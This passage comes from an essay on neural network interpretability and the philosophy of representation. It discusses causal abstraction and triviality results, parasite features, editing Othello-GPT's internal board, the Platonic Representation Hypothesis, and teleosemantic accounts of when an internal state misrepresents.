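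A part of a network can match a variable perfectly without storing that variable. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a part that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But they could split the part almost perfectly into one piece for each word, so it held the two words rather than the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the networks that compared pairs of objects, so those networks did seem to store whether the objects matched.

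Geiger, Harding and Icard call the general idea abstraction under translation. One recodes the network's variables with a reversible function from a permitted class, such as rotations, and then groups the recoded variables to match the algorithm's variables. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if, under some permitted recoding, interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

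After a rotation, the vehicle is a direction or a region of activation space, which is still fairly concrete. Other translations leave less to point at. Consider this circuit:

D₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
D₂ = same(same(A₁, A₂), same(A₃, A₄))
C = D₂

D₂ computes the answer directly from the four inputs, and D₁ affects nothing. Yet the recoding B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = same(D₁, D₂) is reversible and yields the original algorithm. Under this recoding, setting B₁ to 1 means fixing D₁ at 1 and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that compares only A₃ and A₄.

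Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle for "the shapes match" in this circuit can't be a set of points in its state space. We can identify it only through the operation that makes the circuit represent that content. This greatly broadens the idea of a vehicle. D₁ would fail an ordinary test of whether the circuit uses it, because removing it never changes the answer, and many people would deny that the circuit compares the shapes as a separate step.

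### The triviality argument

If recoding lets us find a step that the circuit doesn't seem to take, it might let us find any step. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar worry about physical systems in general. A rock passes through a series of physical states over ten minutes. Someone could pair each state, in order, with a state of a program and say that the rock has run the program. By this standard, almost any physical system performs any computation.

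The usual reply is that such a pairing covers only what actually happened. A computer would have gone through different states if its input had been different, and the parts of its state would have affected one another as the program requires. Causal abstraction also requires this, because the network and the algorithm must agree under interventions.

But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't enough if researchers may use any reversible map. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that the swapped values are ones that inputs or earlier swaps can produce. Besides solving the task, the network must meet four conditions:

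- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation vector.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a complicated enough map can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Each input has its own activation vector, so the map can recover the input from the vector, compute B₁ and put the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can return an activation vector that makes the network produce the algorithm's output.

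The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether it could. In small networks that compare two pairs, linear maps fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network stores its variables. Non-linear maps fitted nearly perfectly in every layer, and also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

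They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, although those models couldn't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it with almost perfect accuracy from the start.

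Some searches failed. In the small networks, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable copied the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. The maps for the language models also failed when the test sentences used names missing from the maps' training data.

### Interventions that mislead

The theorem requires very flexible maps, but simple maps can also give misleading results. The invented network from the previous section chooses a singular or plural verb from an entry n. Its activation vector could also have an entry g that is 2 for feminine subjects and −2 for masculine ones, and that no later layer uses. For the singular subjects "the man" and "the woman", (g, n) would then be (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and the network would choose a singular verb for both.

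We can now rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees and swap the one that lies along the diagonal, (g + n)/√2. Copying it from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 to both g and n. This changes n from −1 to 1 and raises the probability of a plural verb from 0.05 to 0.95. The network ignores gender, but the swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature (*Parasite Features*, 2026). It combines a direction that separates the inputs with another that changes the output, although the network doesn't connect the two. Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found one linking gender to verb number in the language model Pythia-1B.

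They also found one where a researcher might well have expected a real variable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to the tens column, and a benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models use a variable for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activation space in which swaps changed the tens digit as the hypothesis predicts. But removing that part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the supposed variable, but it isn't proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal. The model might also represent the carry in some non-linear way.

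Interventions can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two classes of input, A and B. One unit is inactive for every natural input of either class. When an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to one of the B states, the output changes to A, as expected. This seems to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses, since the change comes entirely from the inactive unit while the two units that normally signal A stay at 0.

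Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, produce unnatural states. Some of these states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. To reduce the others, they trained the alignment with an extra penalty that moves altered vectors towards averages of natural vectors with the same variable values. In a language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They point out that the penalty lowers the risk of switching on idle pathways but doesn't remove it.

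### Which mappings to accept

One reply to the triviality argument is to restrict the maps, usually to rotations or other linear functions. A linear restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly, so the search may miss a variable that is encoded another way. Some small recurrent networks, for example, are known to store a sequence nonlinearly, by giving the symbol at each position a different order of magnitude. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers who drop the restriction have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Parasite features show that even a linear restriction isn't always enough to answer the triviality argument.

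Another reply is to require that the alignment generalise. Suppose a child has mastered the task with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has a general representation of sameness, they should also be able to do the task with arrows. If they can't, Geiger, Harding and Icard would say that the child at best represents sameness within a narrower range. The language-model maps that failed on new names also fail this test.

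Demanding generalisation is the more attractive reply because it doesn't assume that networks encode variables linearly. But the new inputs have to differ enough from the old ones. The parasite features worked on held-out examples because those were of the same kind as the training examples. How different the new inputs should be depends on what the researcher takes the task to be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets an experimenter control the output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that the steps of an explanation match the network's activations, not only its outputs, and they connect understanding with compression. An eight-layer map that fits an algorithm to a random network does badly by this standard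 because most of the structure is in the map, not the network.

A researcher applying the standard has to count the map's complexity as part of the explanation. This may bring back the assumption about encoding, depending on how the researcher measures complexity. A rotation is simple if the basic operations are sums and products of vectors, but a measure built on other operations could favour other maps.

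A researcher can also run the same search on an untrained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this and found that rotations failed in small random networks, but their accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score on a trained network is therefore better evidence when the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size.

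## Testing whether a map-like structure guides what the network does

The algorithm for the matching task uses arbitrary codes, so it would work just as well if a programmer swapped the codes for "match" and "different" throughout. Drivers using a road map, however, rely on the arrangement of the dots, and would get lost if the printer put Leeds where London should be. Researchers have reported map-like arrangements inside language models, including layouts of colours, cities and the squares of an Othello board. Finding such an arrangement is much easier than showing that the network uses it as a map.

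### Four conditions taken from road maps

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, answers Ramsey's job description challenge by starting from something that everyone accepts as a representation, a road map, and listing what it does for its user. An internal structure that does the same things then has a good claim to be a representation. The list has four conditions:

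- Structural similarity: relations among the marks on the map mirror relations among the places.
- Action guidance: the user decides where to go by consulting the map, and tends to succeed because it matches the terrain.
- Decouplability: the user can consult the map when the terrain is out of sight.
- Error detection: the user can find out that the map is wrong, which needs tests of its own.

Structural similarity can be partial. An architect planning a housing estate needs a much more detailed map than a tourist, who would find the architect's map confusing. Decouplability also comes in degrees. A satellite navigation system lets a driver prepare for a turn that isn't yet in view, while someone in a European flat can study a map of Tokyo without ever going there.

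The place cells in a rat's hippocampus are the standard biological example. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, even though they aren't side by side in the brain, so the pattern of co-activation mirrors the layout of those surroundings. Before a rat runs along a path, the cells for that path sometimes fire in the order the rat will pass the places. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in supposing that rats use this "preplay" to choose the shortest route. If they do, the pattern guides action and works offline, before the rat reaches the places concerned.

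Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, treat the four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation but allow for other kinds of representation. A network state could therefore fail one of the conditions and still represent something.

### Why guiding action is not enough

Some philosophers require a representation to guide action but not to be similar to what it represents. Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg hold, roughly, that a state represents a thing for a system if the system normally uses such states to guide its actions towards that thing. Mark Bickhard holds that when a state readies an animal for an action, it represents the conditions under which the action would succeed.

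In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski objects that this theory counts too many things as representations. If having content is just leading to an action that can succeed or fail, we can describe the action and its conditions of success without the word "represents". Gładziejewski's main example is a simulated creature that Randall Beer studied in 2003. A small neural network moves it sideways so that it catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Beer found no model of the surroundings inside it, and no internal state that correlated systematically with only circles or only diamonds. But patterns of activity in the middle layer compete to produce catching or avoiding, and each of these actions can fail. Bickhard's theory would therefore count the patterns as representations.

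Bickhard could accept this result. But by a similar standard, almost any direction that steers a language model's behaviour would count as a representation of the circumstances in which that behaviour is appropriate.

Similarity is not enough for representation either, even when success depends on it. A key opens a lock because its shape matches the lock's, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore relies on all four conditions together.

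### Why correspondence is cheap

Suppose that some vehicles v stand in a relation V, and some things in the world stand in a relation H. Artiga, drawing on Shea, says that there is a structural correspondence between them if a function f maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair i and j,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

For the rat, V might be "strongly excites" and H might be "is next to". Two cells would then excite each other strongly exactly when their places are adjacent.

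If we can choose V freely, such a correspondence always exists between sets of the same size. We can pair the vehicles with the things at random and define V as the relation that holds between two vehicles whenever H holds between the things they are paired with, which makes the formula true by definition.

Restricting V to something natural, such as order along a direction in activation space, helps less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher has activation vectors for 1,000 cities, each with 4,096 entries. If the vectors are linearly independent, the equations

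w · hᵢ = yᵢ

have a solution w for any choice of the numbers yᵢ. One direction will put the cities in order of latitude, and another will put them in order of randomly assigned numbers. Testing the direction on new cities can rule out this kind of fit, but it still doesn't show that the network uses the direction.

### Whether detectors are maps too

Correspondences also occur in very simple devices. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes, switching the furnace on or off. The strip's possible shapes mirror the possible temperatures, and the device seems to depend on this. Some critics conclude that detectors are structural representations. If they are right, it is harder to argue that maps can meet Ramsey's challenge where detectors fail it.

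Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, reply with an imagined intervention. Suppose someone alters the thermostat's strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat still works as long as each shape switches the furnace correctly, so the relations among the shapes make no difference to how well it works. But if someone distorted the co-activation pattern of a rat's place cells, the rat should get worse at finding food, and the greater the distortion, the worse it should get.

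One could object that the intervention changes only the rat's brain, so the cause must be the brain's state rather than its similarity to the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that a change in the brain determines what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze. If someone had rearranged the maze to match the distorted pattern, that pattern would lead the rat to the food.

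They also distinguish maps from detectors by what controls behaviour. Someone who knows a route well can react to each landmark, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A person following satellite navigation depends instead on a process inside the device, which computes turns before they come into view.

Artiga accepts that many detectors fail the test, but doubts that the test cleanly separates detectors from maps. Bees can learn that yellow flowers contain nectar. The link between two of their internal states then corresponds to the link between colour and food, and this correspondence helps them find food. If a child paints the flowers pink and the bees learn to look for pink, that association stops leading them to food once the paint disappears. This simple association passes the test, although few people would call it a map.

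We could demand more, for example that some component responds to the relation between the vehicles, that the system performs varied mathematical operations on them, or that it can use them offline. The rat's map probably meets all these demands. But Artiga suspects that these extra features are what make it such a clear case of representation, since much simpler mechanisms also exploit correspondences. The features also don't reliably occur together. A body clock, for example, is a detector that can work offline, since it can keep time for days without daylight.

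Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, argues that some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. If that is true and detectors aren't representations, the conditions don't answer Ramsey's challenge. Even if Facchin is right, the imagined thermostat is still useful for interpretability because it suggests an experiment. A researcher can disturb the relations among a network's states while preserving what each state does individually, and see whether performance gets worse.

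### Exploiting a correspondence

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies these ideas to models that handle only text. Williams requires that a model exploit a correspondence and that this explain its success at a task.

The model's processing must therefore be sensitive to that relation. If neurons differed slightly in hue, their hues might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to the hues. The structure's match with a particular target must also help explain the model's success. Distances between states of a frog's brain could, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its own states, their match with the asteroids wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

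Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When language models answered questions about capital cities, certain layers added a vector to the current activation, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The experimenters then added the same vector in other contexts, where it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right capital up the model's ranking. Williams speculates that a model given the example of France and Paris computes the offset between their vectors and applies it to Poland, in which case a relation between vectors would affect the answer. The experiment shows only that adding the vector works, and a model could have stored that vector without comparing the vectors for France and Paris.

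Even when a model uses a relation among its internal states, that relation may represent something other than what researchers assume. For example, a model's internal layout of countries and capitals could match both how they are related in the world and how often their names occur together in text. Williams proposes changing the layout to fit one of these more closely, then the other, and comparing the effects on performance. This requires cases where the two differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". The experimenter must also decide what counts as success for a model trained only on text, which depends on what functions the model is taken to have.

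### Colours, places and dates

In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the resulting activation vectors with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for colour. According to Williams, two methods of analysis showed a modest but statistically significant correspondence, in that terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations.

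Comparing a model's word vectors with a colour chart can give evidence that the two correspond, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that correspondence. If the vectors for "violet" and "turquoise" are close, later layers might treat the two words alike, which could help the model. The closeness could also reflect how people use the words, since terms for similar colours may occur in similar sentences.

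In a 2024 paper, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for maps and timelines in Llama 2 and Pythia models. Using linear probes, they could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from activations in certain layers. Along some directions, the values for events followed chronological order, so the activations preserved an order that exists outside the text. Like the study of colours, this doesn't establish that the order helps the models do anything.

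Chen and colleagues tested this for places in 2023. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and used them to push the activations for a city towards or away from the values that fit its true position. The models then had to complete sentences saying which country the city is in. Pushing the activations away from the true position made the answers much worse, while pushing them towards it produced a much smaller but still statistically significant improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the models were already close to their best.

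This comes close to the imagined experiment on the rat, but Williams has two reservations. Chen and colleagues scored the answers against real geography, although the models had learned only to predict text. They also didn't compare the spatial layout with a rival layout based on which words occur together.

A large push can also do general damage unrelated to geography. A push of the same size in a random direction would show how much of this damage to expect.

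### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello offers a cleaner case because its rules determine exactly which moves are legal in each position. Othello-GPT is a network with about 25 million parameters, and over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Beckmann and Queloz note that it also predicted legal moves in unfamiliar branches of the game tree, so it wasn't just repeating memorized games.

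A low probe error doesn't show that the model uses a board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the probe itself could have computed the board from the list of moves. To test whether the model uses one, Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), recorded the probe's output and the model's predicted moves. They then edited the activations until the probe's output differed in a single square, and checked whether the model now predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

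An example from the opening shows why this is a demanding test. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. After Black opens with F5, Black has discs on D5, E4, E5 and F5, and White has one on D4. White's legal moves are D6, F4 and F6. Suppose we edit the model's state so that D5 is white. D6 is no longer legal, F4 and F6 still are, and F3 and G5 become legal. No real game can reach this position, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. A model whose predictions changed this way couldn't be copying them from a remembered game, and general damage to its activations would be unlikely to produce exactly these changes.

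Li and colleagues found that the predictions changed to match the edited boards. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results with a simpler edit. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Nanda's team shifted the state for an empty square along a single direction, which made the model treat the square as occupied by the current player.

These experiments meet Williams's demand better than the studies of colours and places do. The edited state no longer matches the real game, and the model's moves become wrong for that game in the way you would expect from the mismatch. The same moves would have been right if the real board had changed in the same way.

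### World model or local heuristics

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh and colleagues found that the edits succeeded mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers did not work, perhaps because earlier layers had already determined the model's moves. The weaker effect late in the game is a bigger problem for the idea that a single internal board guides every move. They suggest that the model may then rely only on "surface statistics", since few continuations remain. They also found that shallow networks make less causal use of the board, although linear board representations appear even in models with one layer and one attention head.

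*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a definition of "world model" that networks can meet approximately. It cites 2023 investigations indicating that Othello-GPT has an internal world model but also uses various brittle heuristics. On this view, an approximate world model explains only part of a network's behaviour.

A heuristic counts against the world model if it bypasses the network's representation of the board and goes straight from recent moves to a prediction. "If D5 is black, D4 is white and D6 is empty, White may play D6" is a local rule, but it takes its input from that representation, so a network made up of many such rules would still be exploiting the correspondence between the representation and the board. Editing the representation can distinguish the two kinds of rule, because only predictions that depend on it should change to match the edit.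 The late-game results are what one would expect if the model bypasses the representation more often late in the game, but they don't establish that it does.

Othello-GPT does less well on decouplability. Its state for a square can depend on a move made long ago, so it isn't just a reaction to the latest token. But the task only requires the model to predict legal moves in the current position. A rat may try out a route in its head before choosing it, but a model can predict legal moves without trying out a sequence of them in advance, and none of these edits tests whether it does so. Evidence of planning would have to come from systems that play to win.

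The correspondence also doesn't determine which squares the states are about. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so the internal states correspond to the rotated board just as well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the link between each move token and a particular square as a convention, one of the "bridge principles" that connect the model to the game. Only this convention makes a state about F5 rather than C4.

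### Facchin's doubt about weights and activation spaces

Facchin doubts that neural networks contain anything that resembles its target in the required sense. The definition of structural similarity that Gładziejewski uses requires a one-to-one mapping between parts of the vehicle and parts of the target. Weights don't seem to allow such a mapping, because each weight helps store many things and each thing depends on many weights. If one weight could correspond to several things, a structure containing it would be correct if any of several situations held, which brings back the disjunction problem.

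In 2006 O'Brien and Opie trained small networks to classify colours and treated all the weights leading into a unit as one larger part. Each group of weights resembled the average spectrum of one colour. Facchin replies that this matches groups with colours, but doesn't show that relations among the groups mirror relations among the colours.

Activation spaces look more promising, and Facchin grants that a whole space may mirror a domain. But a vehicle has to be a concrete state, and the space is a mathematical description of all the states a network could be in. Facchin also thinks we can't leave the weights out of the comparison, since training makes a network more accurate by changing them.

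The last point isn't convincing. Better surveying instruments lead to better maps without being part of them, and weights could produce and use a map made of activations in the same way. The point about concrete states is stronger, and it applies to the study of colours, where the layout appears only when researchers compare activations from many prompts. It is weaker against Othello-GPT, because the model's activations carry the states of all 64 squares at once during a single game, and researchers can change one without changing the others.

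Even so, it's unclear whether the squares' layout is in the activations. D5 lies between D4 and D6, but the editing experiments don't show that the directions for these squares are arranged in a corresponding way. The activations might record only the state of each square, while the later layers' weights supply the layout. If someone exchanged the directions for two squares and rewired the layers that write and read them, the model would play as before, like the thermostat with the altered strip. Othello-GPT gives good evidence that a network can represent a board, but weaker evidence that it does so by structural correspondence in the strict sense.

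### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis starts from a correspondence between one network and another. For a network f, we can record how similar it makes each pair of inputs:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

This table is called a kernel. Two networks are aligned if their kernels are similar, even if their individual activations look nothing alike. In Huh and colleagues' idealised account of what models converge on, the dot product for two events a and b matches their pointwise mutual information,

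PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

which measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance.

Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue that such a match doesn't fix content. Alignment can show that two models organise their inputs alike, but not why a state represents dogs instead of dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, since both models might respond to horses in poor light as they do to dogs. Similarly, two road maps based on the same outdated survey match perfectly, and may both show a bridge that is no longer there. Landau and Keren think the evidence may show only that training on large amounts of data leads models to organise information in similar ways because doing so is useful.

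*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge on one. This seems too quick, because the formula for PMI does describe a pattern that a kernel could approach. It is harder to say which events the pattern concerns. For a language model, they could be things happening in the world or words occurring together, the same ambiguity that Williams found in the case of capital cities.

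The measurements themselves have also come under attack. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that larger models can appear more aligned because their size creates more opportunities for accidental agreement. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that two networks give n inputs completely unrelated random vectors of length 1, each with d entries. A common score, centred kernel alignment, is then roughly

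d / (d + n)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks score about 0.09 if their activation vectors have 100 entries, 0.5 if they have 1,000 and 0.8 if they have 4,000. In both kernels, each input is perfectly similar to itself, and in wide networks its similarity to every other input is close to zero, so the two kernels look alike. A different score counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Unrelated networks share about 1% of the ten nearest neighbours, whatever their width.

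Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the scores to allow for chance agreement. Landau and Keren report that many of the alignment effects then disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, after calibration, centred kernel alignment largely stops growing with model size, but the overlap between nearest neighbours still grows. They point out that Huh's group had relied on neighbour overlap. Much of the original observation therefore still holds, but not the conclusion that whole representations converge. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models become more alike in which inputs they represent as close neighbours.

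That agreement would need the same further testing as any other correspondence. Two models may both place "violet" next to "purple" because the colours look alike or because people use the words in similar sentences. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the shared structure enables each model to do, which means choosing a task and intervening on the structure in both models.

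## Settling what would make a state correct or incorrect

A researcher may know what a state correlates with and how later layers use it, and still not know when it is wrong. Judging that requires picking one of the state's many correlates as its content, and correlation alone doesn't determine which one. An influential approach is to choose based on what the state is supposed to do. That might depend on how developers trained the network or on what people now use it for, and the same activation can be correct by one standard and incorrect by the other.

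### Horses, and cows at night

Fodor's standard example of the disjunction problem is someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. Suppose that an image network examines 10,000 photographs: 950 of horses, 50 of cows at night and 9,000 of other things. One of its internal states is active for all the horses and all the cows at night, and for nothing else. There are then at least two candidates for its content:

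| Content | Errors in 1,000 activations | Correlation with the state | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 50 (5%) | 0.97 | 0.42 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 0 (0%) | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |

The disjunction fits better on every measure, and would with other numbers too. If the mistakes are added to the content, they count as successes, so the best-fitting content is always "whatever activates this state".

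Brevity gives little reason to prefer "horse" to "horse-shaped thing", which is almost as short and fits perfectly if darkness hides the cows' horns. Landau and Keren point out that the causal path from an animal to an internal state has many stages, including the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina. Correlation doesn't single out any of these stages as what the state represents.

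*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, explains why this matters for interpretability. To find a network's representation of horses, most methods look for a state that is active if and only if horses are present. If the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, the state that represents horses will fail that test. Because the state seems to have two meanings, a researcher may discard it or give it a mixed label, even though it represents only horses and is sometimes wrong.

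The apparent mistake may also come from the researcher's tools. For example, an autoencoder feature for words starting with L was inactive for "lion". Later layers may also correct the mistake. Before concluding that the network is wrong, researchers should check that it goes on to treat the cow as a horse.

### Whether failed predictions are enough

A reader of the dialogue thinks failed predictions are enough to settle what would make a state correct or incorrect. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when they switch on a torch, and they will be wrong. If they had expected to see either animal, their state might mean "horse or cow at night".

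In the example, this difference is measurable. Suppose later layers use the state to predict what the animal will look like in daylight. If they give a horse a probability of 0.95 and a cow 0.05, their average loss is 0.29 bits per activation. If they give a horse 0.999 and a cow 0.001, their average loss is 0.50 bits. Later layers that make the more confident prediction use the state as if it meant "horse", and nearly all of their loss comes from the cows.

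This is a good test when something later confirms or refutes the prediction, as the next frame does for a network that predicts video. But the test works only if we already know what the prediction is about. If the prediction could be about "the coat of a horse or a cow", it hasn't failed. In the video case, training settles what the prediction is about by comparing it with a particular frame, so the reply depends on a standard that training provides.

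Training compares a language model's prediction with the actual next token. Petersen observes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting its text very well, so it isn't wrong by its own standard. If failed predictions were the only errors, many false sentences would not count as errors.

### What a state is supposed to do

Teleosemantics explains a state's content by its function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise isn't what helped animals with hearts survive. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, so it is malfunctioning. Similarly, a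 state with the function of indicating horses misrepresents whenever a cow activates it, however often that happens.

Dretske had tried a simpler solution. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of the period in which the system learns to use it. Suppose that the horse network trained on photographs of horses but never saw a cow at night. Throughout training, an active state r meant that

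P(horse | r) = 1

so the later cows would be errors. But P(horse or cow at night | r) was also 1 throughout training. Looking only at the learning period therefore doesn't exclude the disjunction. We also have to ask why learning kept the state, which is a question about its function.

Ruth Millikan bases a state's content on the function of its consumer, the part of the system that uses the state. When a frog snaps at a small dark moving thing, the snap helps only if the thing is food, so on her view the frog's state means something like "food here" and is wrong about an inedible pellet. Karen Neander bases content on the function of the producer, the part that creates the state. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to small dark moving things, so on her view the state is right about the pellet and is wrong only when the visual system malfunctions.

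The same disagreement arises for the horse network. Later layers use the state to output the label "horse", which is correct only for horses, so Millikan's approach favours "horse". Earlier layers produce the state in response to an outline, so Neander's approach may favour "horse-shaped thing", in which case the 50 cows at night aren't errors. A paper listed on PhilArchive discusses Peter Schulte's extension of Neander's theory, in which perceptual constancies, such as seeing an object as the same colour in different light, are central. This suggests testing whether the state stays the same when the horse turns round, lies down or stands in fog. If it does, it more plausibly represents the animal than any one outline.

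In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) begins with what the whole system achieves. He defines a task function, roughly, as an outcome that a system produces robustly across a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilised. Williams lists three such processes: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. On Shea's account, a state represents the condition whose correlation or correspondence with the state explains how the system achieves the outcome.

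Shea proposes that, at least in many central cases, task functions determine which behaviours count as successes. For the frog, the successful outcome is catching flies or nutritious objects, because that outcome stabilised the snapping. For the horse network, it is labelling horses correctly. This version of teleosemantics suits networks best because it accepts learning as a source of functions, so a network can have functions without having ancestors.

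### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, would walk home, greet Davidson's friends and seem to think about them. But Swampman's internal states have no history of selection, so on these theories they have no content. Cao thinks that making content depend on history also fits poorly with scientific practice, because neuroscientists and psychologists posit representations to explain how a system works now.

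Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, notes that many philosophers consider the standard response to Swampman conclusive: scientific categories need not follow our first impressions. Swampman would look human, for example, but wouldn't belong to the species *Homo sapiens* if membership depends on ancestry. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states have no settled content at first but thinks they could soon gain some, once Swampman starts to learn from feedback and some of its behaviour stabilises because it succeeds.

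A random number generator could, in principle, produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models, but only one would have been trained. Shea's reply helps less here, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so the randomly generated model would learn nothing from its mistakes unless someone trained it further. An ordinary copy of a trained model doesn't have this problem, because training explains its weights.

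Nobody will ever come across such a lucky model, but if a model's history determines what its states represent, researchers can't fully settle what a state represents from the weights alone. They also need to know how the model was made.

### What training selects for

In a classifier, we can see quite precisely what standard training applies. If the loss is cross-entropy, the gradient for the score z that the network gives to "horse" is

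∂L/∂z = p − y

where p is the probability it gives to "horse", and y is 1 if the photograph's label is "horse" and 0 if it is anything else. Training lowers the score when this number is positive and raises it when it is negative.

Suppose the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cow at night. If the label is "cow", the gradient is 0.9, and training makes a large correction. If the person who labelled the photograph also mistook the cow for a horse, the gradient is −0.1, and training makes the network slightly more likely to repeat the mistake. If the training set contains no cows at night, training never tests the network's response to them.

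Another reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue thinks this last case defeats any account based on past selection. Nothing selected against responding to cows at night, and the response to this cow is a by-product of earlier successes, just like the response to any new horse. The reader suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the response was a malfunction if it later leads someone to correct the network. But then whether a state is wrong today could depend on whether a company retrains the model next year.

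A better answer is that training kept the state because the training photographs showed horses. Adding "or cow at night" doesn't improve this explanation. That counts against the state representing "horse or cow at night", but not against it representing "horse-shaped thing", because the horses' shape explains the earlier layers' success equally well.

It is also unclear whether training gives functions to individual parts of a network. Suppose one neuron responds to horses and submarines, and another to horses and tarantulas. Only horses activate both, so a network can use the pair to recognise horses perfectly. Gradient descent adjusts each neuron's weights only according to their effect on the network's output, and here the output has no mistake to correct. The function of indicating horses belongs to the pair, and it would be wrong to say that the first neuron misrepresents a submarine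 as a horse.

### Next words and human ratings

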